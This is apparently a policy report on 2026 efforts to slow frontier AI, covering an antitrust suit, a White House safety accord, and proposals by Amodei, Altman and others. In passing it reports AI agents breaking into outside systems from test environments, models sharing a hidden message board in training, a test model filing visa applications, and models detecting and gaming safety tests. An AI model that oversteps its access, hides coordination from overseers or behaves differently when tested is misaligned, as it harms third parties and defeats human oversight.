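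The plaintiffs objected only to a private agreement among the companies to slow down. They accepted that any company may slow down by itself, and they did not claim that the companies' safety fears were fake. They also had no objection to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

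Their case relies on the executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) sets out the sequence. On 12 September Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint treats Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

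The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Altman had promised to admit evaluators and endorsed pacing in general terms, but none of the leaders had publicly said how long a delay would last. Companies can also talk about safety for weeks without discussing release dates. The case against SpaceX looks weakest, because it rests largely on Musk's three-word post and Lehane did not name SpaceX as a participant in the talks. Altman's warning against waiting for rivals helps OpenAI, because a company willing to slow down on its own does not need an agreement.

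Amodei wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure companies that caution would not ruin them, but an antitrust lawyer would see a description of a cartel, which lets its members offer customers less without losing them to a competitor.

A good motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it argued, price competition would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The court said that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that anyone who wants an exception for an industry should ask Congress. The government has also challenged agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused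 American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting that they had.

The engineers' case is uncomfortably close to Amodei's argument, though it concerned prices, and a court might be more willing to allow joint safety standards. Roughly, the legal risks without an exemption are these:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Very low |
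| Several jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Very low, because the law protects lobbying |
| They share findings about dangerous behaviour | Low, if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
| They adopt common safety tests | Moderate, depending on whom the tests shut out |
| They agree to delay stronger models | High |
| They obey a speed limit set by law | Very low |

The damages could be large. In a made-up example, a slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of 10 million customers. Their loss over a year is $120 million, and a Sherman Act violation carries triple damages, so the companies would owe $360 million. Even the $1 loss would be hard to prove, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without the slowdown or what harm it might have done.

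An exemption would remove some of this risk, but its breadth matters. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver and said the government would not need to take part in the conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's label refers to a business moat, a barrier that keeps competitors away. Hanley and Rao had a similar suspicion.

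The label is only partly right. An exemption would let the leading companies slow down together, but it would not stop others from overtaking them, so it would be a poor moat by itself. The danger is that the companies might also agree on prices, or on safety standards that only large companies can meet. The government handled this problem in 2020, when it gave medical suppliers some antitrust protection so that they could coordinate deliveries during the pandemic, and federal officials supervised the meetings. A similar arrangement would be safer than the waiver Amodei described, since officials would hear what the companies agreed.

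An American waiver would also not protect the companies in Europe, where, as Constantin points out, no authority grants such waivers. Companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although the agreement did not involve prices.

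These objections left the companies with few options. Sacks told them to slow down voluntarily, the plaintiffs said the companies could not agree to do so together, and any company that slowed down alone would risk losing its market. A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid the antitrust problem, but Trump and Huang opposed new rules. Gonzalez noted that experts feared the chance to pass any rules would disappear as the November midterm elections approached.

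### Sanders: the plan is too weak

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, by contrast, complained that Amodei's plan did not go far enough. He was right about its immediate effect, because admitting evaluators does not slow AI development.

Sanders had called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium would be easier to check than a limit on research, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and it would not depend on the companies' cooperation. But AI companies could keep training models in their existing data centres or build new ones abroad, and hospitals and small businesses that had nothing to do with frontier AI could end up paying more for computing.

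## The White House accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted the leaders of the main American AI companies at the White House, 15 days after calling the idea of an AI slowdown a "sick conspiracy". Six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised outside checks of the kind Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier, but did not agree to any limit on how fast they develop AI.

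Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, not superintelligence. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. While the leaders were in Washington, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

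### The four commitments

The agreement fills one page, with a second for the signatures. The fullest description comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
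2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

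The fourth layer gives auditors a direct line to independent directors, which makes warnings harder to suppress. It addresses a problem at OpenAI, where warnings reportedly went to the same people who were in a hurry. How well this works depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace a director who displeases him.

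The first layer also covers models that a company is still testing, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is broader than the position Jensen Huang of Nvidia had defended two weeks before the accord, which was caution about releasing models.

Several layers are better than one only if they miss different problems. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor each miss 1 problem in 5. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 problem in 125 gets past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three rely on the same incomplete records, they will tend to miss the same problems, and as many as 1 in 5 could get through. For example, an auditor who read only OpenAI's own monitoring reports would have missed the message board that its models shared in training.

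### Who signed and who did not

| Company | Signed by | Response to Amodei's call for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Made the call |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Agreed, but promised nothing specific |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Hassabis supported the direction; Pichai did not join him |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Did not join |
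| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Opposed it |

Brockman signed for OpenAI, probably because Altman was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Pichai's signature matters more than Hassabis's endorsement because Pichai runs Google.

Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list of signatories in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), although both signed the voluntary commitments of 2023 and train their own models. Microsoft's absence is more surprising because Satya Nadella had supported Amodei's call. No Chinese developer signed either, so the accord does not cover models like Moonshot's.

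### What became of Amodei's three steps

| What Amodei asked for on 12 September | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Governments require evaluators at every frontier company | A voluntary promise by six companies |
| Common safety standards among companies in democratic countries | Regular meetings of the six to set standards and best practices |
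| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| A narrow waiver from competition law | Nothing |
| Verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

The accord kept the principle of outside checking and extended it to companies that had not offered it in reply to Amodei, but it weakened the check itself. An evaluator with an employee's access can look for problems that nobody has mentioned, whereas an auditor assessing a list of controls may see only what the company hands over. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

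The auditors also report to the board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the audit findings. Anthropic's June framework would have required a published review.

The accord omits the limit on pace, which was the purpose of Amodei's essay. The four layers concern how well a company manages its existing models, not how soon it builds new ones, so a company could pass every audit while doubling its speed. Amodei's two reasons for wanting more time were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement. Better monitoring addresses the first but does much less about the second.

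The accord is legally safer because it does not limit the pace of development. A signed limit would have given the customers suing four of the companies the evidence they lacked. The regular meetings still carry some legal risk because a presidential accord does not suspend antitrust law.

Amodei's third step fared worst. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the time of the signing, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A long American slowdown that China didn't join would use up the American lead, so Trump's refusal also weakened the case for the second step.

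### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He also praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen in the industry.

Trump explained his reliance on the companies by saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This undercut the accord the companies had just signed, because its third commitment calls for an outsider to do something close to that. If Trump is right, the audits will be of little use, and he has given no other reason why the government could not require them.

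The signatories disagreed less about the text than about whether more was needed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" and that safety did not conflict with innovation. Amodei still spoke of "very real risks", but after the meeting he talked about winning the AI race safely rather than slowing it.

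The text can be read either way. According to Mascellino, the signatories commit to the measures regardless, and accept that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering binding regulation. That probably overstates the White House's interest, since Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Basu calls the reference to future laws vague.

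The promises may have more legal force than Trump's phrase implies. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that break their published privacy promises. A company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned could face the same charge. But the FTC would have to choose to bring the case, and Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

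### A gain or a substitute for regulation?

The promise of outside audits is the best argument that the accord was a real gain. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 a year earlier, and Meta and Google, two of the six companies in the accord, had not supported even that milder bill. The six made the promise without waiting for Congress. The accord also gives employees, journalists and investors a short list of things to ask about, so they can question the companies more easily than they could if the accord said only that safety matters.

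The case against the accord is that governments accept voluntary promises when they do not want to regulate. In Duball's article, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the risks. The companies had made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, and researchers could find public evidence of compliance with only about half of them. The main fault of both sets of commitments is that nobody outside the companies has the job of checking whether they comply. The auditors check a company's controls, but a company that never hired an auditor would face no penalty.

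The accord has much the same structure as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. That law requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and most large ones to have an outside auditor examine their internal financial controls. It also set up a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts, but the accord does neither. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, addresses the question "Who audits the AI auditors?", and its headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal. The loophole exists, though Avani Desai would profit from closing it because her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind.

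The accord probably displaced very little regulation in September 2026, because no federal bill was close to passing and Trump had rejected new rules before the meeting. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". The accord may impede regulation later if it lets legislators say that the companies are already handling the matter. Amodei, at least, did not treat the accord as a settlement, and was asking for legislation again within two months.

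Courts may supply some of the pressure that the accord lacks. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action in San Francisco accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law in the Hugging Face attack, and argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If they win on that point, every signatory will have a financial reason to keep the promise about hacking.

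### From promises to deadlines

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC. The agency missing from Trump's list in September therefore gained a leading role within a week.

A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The incident prompted the task force's first formal action. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the force had adopted a charter and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The reporting instruction goes beyond the accord, whose four commitments send reports to a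 company's directors, not to the government. It could also fill a gap in SB 53, which does not require companies to report most break-ins that hurt nobody.

The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the task force and agreed on some. Stan sets them out:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
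| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on progress | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement, because by early January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The deadlines did not change that, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

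The companies will have to do very different amounts of work to meet the deadlines. Anthropic already had METR's evaluators in its offices and a contract with Accenture, so it can meet the second deadline without doing anything new. Google and xAI had announced no embedded evaluators and have more to do, though they could fulfill the promise by using an ordinary auditor with limited access.

Each company will also write its own minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor who will judge its controls. An auditor hired before the standards are written could help make them stricter, but could just as easily approve weak ones if they depend on the company for future work. The companies set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before anyone from outside had assessed any of its controls.

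## 30 November 2026: leaders of four companies call for limits

The White House accord set no limit on how quickly companies may build stronger AI. On 30 November, two months after signing it, Amodei asked legislators for such a limit. Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a different kind of limit. The same day, Hassabis endorsed a British plan to keep people in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for regulation in an interview that week.

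VandeHei and Allen cite a report, from the previous week, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. On 30 November Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

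### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei opened "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" by defending Anthropic's decision to build frontier AI. He thinks the size of the danger depends on the choices developers and governments make, so a careful company can reduce it by setting an example for the rest of the industry. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy a safety method once Anthropic publishes it, and they have a reason to do so if it helps Anthropic attract staff and customers.

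Amodei's main example is recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

Amodei says that a leading company sets a more powerful example, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He also worries that some job candidates praise a practice only to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts talent.

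Events that autumn gave Amodei's argument mixed support. Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but by early December OpenAI had allowed only one short outside project on one system. Amodei now wants more than a good example, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Why Amodei still opposes a pause

Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping development: authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can make AI safe. The last matters most, because he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would be worth more if Anthropic specified what evidence would change its mind.

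Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that America should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. He says America should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

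The two men disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the work takes six months, American companies might finish it without losing their lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, in which case no slowdown in America alone would be long enough.

Nobody knows who is right, but even the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than the lead he describes. He therefore also relies on holding China back, and supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

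### Five principles for a law

Amodei describes his plan as an early outline, and it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
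3. Every frontier AI company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much stronger new model would have to wait before it could help build future ones.
5. A developer could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The third part would supply what Dave Karpf found missing in September, a legal duty to let the evaluators in.

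The power to block models goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which would have let an agency restrict only deployment. The government could now also stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Parekh thinks this power and the capability thresholds together come close to a licence to train. This is true of models above a threshold, whose developers would need to satisfy an agency before going further. Below the thresholds, a company could proceed unless officials objected. Amodei's position is therefore now close to the proposal Altman made to the Senate in 2023 and had abandoned by 2025.

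Amodei wants officials to follow a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His worry is reasonable, because the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details of its concern when it forced the company to cut off foreign users in June. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while researchers are so bad at measuring risk. A good process can at least require officials to give reasons that a company could challenge.

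In September, Amodei had suggested two ways to control the pace of development, which were to cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable or to set capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Lifland prefers caps.

Thresholds give better incentives if officials can tell whether a model is safe. But some models can detect safety tests and may behave differently during them, so a developer could pass a threshold with a model that only appears safe. Inspectors can count chips without assessing how a model will behave. A cap is therefore more reliable until the tests improve. However, Parekh points out that it would directly reduce demand for chips, which would give Nvidia and its investors a strong reason to fight it.

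Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. He opposes weakening liability, so a company that obeyed the new law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

### How the speed limit would work

For years, AI companies have used AI to help build AI, for example to write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, a model might one day build its successor, which would build another, without any person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He thinks no company should do it, and he proposes a waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

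The rule would apply when a company had a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could later lengthen this wait substantially. The model's greater capabilities would be enough to start the wait, even if it had done nothing dangerous.

Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model, A, on 1 March 2027 and wants to build a successor, B. Building B takes 120 days with A's help, or 240 days with help from the company's older model instead. These figures are invented. The waiting period in this example starts when training ends, as it does in Anthropic's own 14-day version.

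| | No rule | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes training | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| A may start helping to build B | 1 March | 15 March | 30 April | 30 May |
| B is ready | 29 June | 6 July | 29 July | 13 August |

A 90-day wait delays B by only 45 days, because the company keeps working on B with the older model. In general, a wait of *W* days delays B by *W* × (1 − *r*) days, where *r* is the speed of that work as a fraction of the speed A would allow, provided B is not finished before the wait ends. Here *r* is 0.5, so the delay is 90 × (1 − 0.5) = 45 days.

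The rule would slow a company more as AI took over more of the research. If the older model were almost useless compared with A, *r* would be close to zero and B would arrive nearly 90 days late. Each model would also have to wait 90 days before it could help build the next, so a chain of models built this way could grow by only about four a year, however fast the AI worked. Without the rule, a fast enough AI might produce four generations in a month.

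Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate the effect, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He acknowledges that these assumptions are generous. Under them, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These middle estimates, which come from very wide ranges, suggest that the rule would help, but that the initial waiting period would provide much less time than the year or two Amodei wanted in September.

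The rule also needs a good definition of "significantly greater". If a 20% improvement on some agreed scale triggered the wait, a company could produce four versions in a row, each 5% better than the last, without triggering it. The fourth would be almost 22% better than the model the company started with (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). An agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait.

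The limits would be hard to enforce, at least under Anthropic's version, because a new model could still do safety work. A tool that finds errors in training code may make the next model safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators would have to check what the model was doing inside the company.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It applies to each new model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI labs to keep up. One would expect this gap from a company that can sustain a long delay only if its rivals must accept one too.

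Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to improve alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model's figure is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose customers by launching later, but its researchers kept looking for better methods while the training run was on hold. By Lifland's figures, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic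 kept to it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Parekh reports that releases will resume when the company has better classifiers, the programs that screen requests for signs of misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building more capable models to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior research leaders, are now doing the same.

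The halt to releases and the staff moves are the most convincing of these steps, because they leave Anthropic with fewer products to sell and fewer people to build the next one. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, and the brokerage Wedbush expected no material effect on revenue or computing costs in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop any of them, as it dropped an earlier safety promise in February.

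### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They think companies should keep building smarter AI but agree on limits to how far it may surpass people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

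Altman and Brockman give a different reason for a limit than Amodei does. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, a company that had solved alignment would still have to hold back, so in principle their memo supports a stricter limit than Amodei's essay does. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

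In practice their limit is much vaguer. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The memo does not explain how society would decide. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). That is a fair description of the memo's immediate effect but too harsh on the principle, since a duty to prove safeguards would restrain a company that couldn't prove them.

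OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a threshold by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so better prediction is a sign of deeper progress. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors how far the company has progressed.

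A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives each possible next fragment a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If *p* were always one half, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

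OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss on this code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore mean a large change in ability, so negotiators would have to set the limit very precisely.

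Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the losses of his company's models on 4 December, along with two objections. Each lab tests its models on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. The score also measures only pretraining, so a company that reached the limit could move its effort to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

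A neutral body could address Kaplan's first objection by testing every lab's models on the same secret text. His second objection is more serious. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated o1 as no more capable than GPT-4o, so companies would also need a measure of the finished model. Pachocki still wanted an agreed limit. "We must establish a stopping point," he said in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December.

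### Hassabis, Burnham and Suleyman

On 30 November, Hassabis endorsed a plan by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, rather than publishing his own. Burnham had called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

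The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a compact could cover Chinese developers that an American law cannot. But G20 agreements have no legal force, and the hotline for AI incidents that the White House began arranging with China in September falls far short of a shared rule. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Hassabis's endorsement is less specific than his July plan for an industry-funded body that would review models before release.

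Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". This was notable because Microsoft had lobbied in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no national rule to replace them. But he did not name a specific rule, so legislators can learn little from his statement about what Microsoft would accept.

| | What they want to limit | Who would enforce it | When it would apply |
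|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Use of new models to build stronger ones, and models too capable for their safeguards | A government agency, helped by outside evaluators | With each significantly stronger model |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI surpasses people | No one named; AI companies would agree on the limits | At capability thresholds they have not set |
| Hassabis | AI that escapes human control | Governments, under a compact they have not written | After an agreement, which Britain will seek in 2027 |
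| Suleyman | Not specified | Regulators | Not specified |

Amodei's fifth principle and the OpenAI memo are more alike than the table suggests, since both would make a company prove its safeguards before building something more capable. Amodei also credited OpenAI for its work on perplexity. The main difference is that he wants an agency with the power to stop a training run. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but without enforcement, a company that broke the rules would gain the advantage they hope to prevent. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products would also carry an antitrust risk, over which four customers had already gone to court.

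### Sacks and the threshold

David Sacks responded to Amodei on 30 November with a charge of "regulatory capture". The charge is based on the fixed costs of complying with regulation. A big lab can spread these costs over a single family of models, but a business that makes many small custom models for other companies might have to pay them for each model.

EconoTimes reports that he also objected to applying the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Anthropic's June framework included the 10²⁵ threshold, and in October Sacks had criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for using it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

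That remark leaves more room for compromise than his talk of capture does. Amodei also says he wants to cover only companies at or near the frontier, so their stated disagreement is over where to draw the line. How much a small developer would pay also depends on other conditions, such as the revenue and spending tests in the June framework.

VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. This is a reason to test the original model thoroughly before release. Testing every customised copy would be unworkable and would impose the repeated costs that Sacks fears.

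*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier AI company. Its summary says his proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That describes Sacks's response but is too broad. OpenAI proposed similar thresholds the same day, and Lifland, who thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak, supports its risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators.

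### Huang at the Senate

Jensen Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on chip export controls on 3 December, three days after Amodei's essay. Senators from both parties questioned him about Nvidia chips smuggled into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). They also pressed him on his relationship with Trump (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*).

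Huang told the committee that America "must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, and American buyers to get the most advanced chips first. He also defended open models, which he said help researchers examine AI and make it safer. These priorities fit his earlier opposition to a slowdown. Open models can help with safety research, but they do not address Amodei's concern about what a company does with a powerful model before outsiders have seen it.

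Huang accepted an argument about smuggling much like the one Amodei makes about the pace of AI. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and described new compliance staff and technology for detecting smuggling. But he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the industry needed the government's help. A company that refuses a suspicious order may lose the sale to a less careful competitor, just as a lab that slows down alone may lose its customers.

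The hearing also mattered for Amodei's plan because it relies on export controls to keep China behind while American companies wait. If smugglers get enough advanced chips into China, Chinese developers can use a 90-day American delay to catch up.

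## Whether the calls have changed the law

By early December 2026, the leaders' calls for safeguards had probably helped shape disclosure laws in a few states, but had not led to any federal law. The table lists the main calls and the strongest official step that followed each one, though the call did not necessarily cause that step.

| Call | Request | Strongest official result | Does it bind? | Time between |
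|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training stronger models | None | – | – |
| Altman, May 2023 | A licensing agency | Biden's order that developers report training runs and test results | Yes, until January 2025 | 5 months |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Compulsory tests that a model must pass | The same order | Yes, until January 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Published safety protocols, with liability after a catastrophe | SB 53, which has the protocols but not the liability | Yes, in California | 14 months |
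| Amodei, June 2025 | A federal disclosure standard | Trump's order that an agency consider one | No | 6 months |
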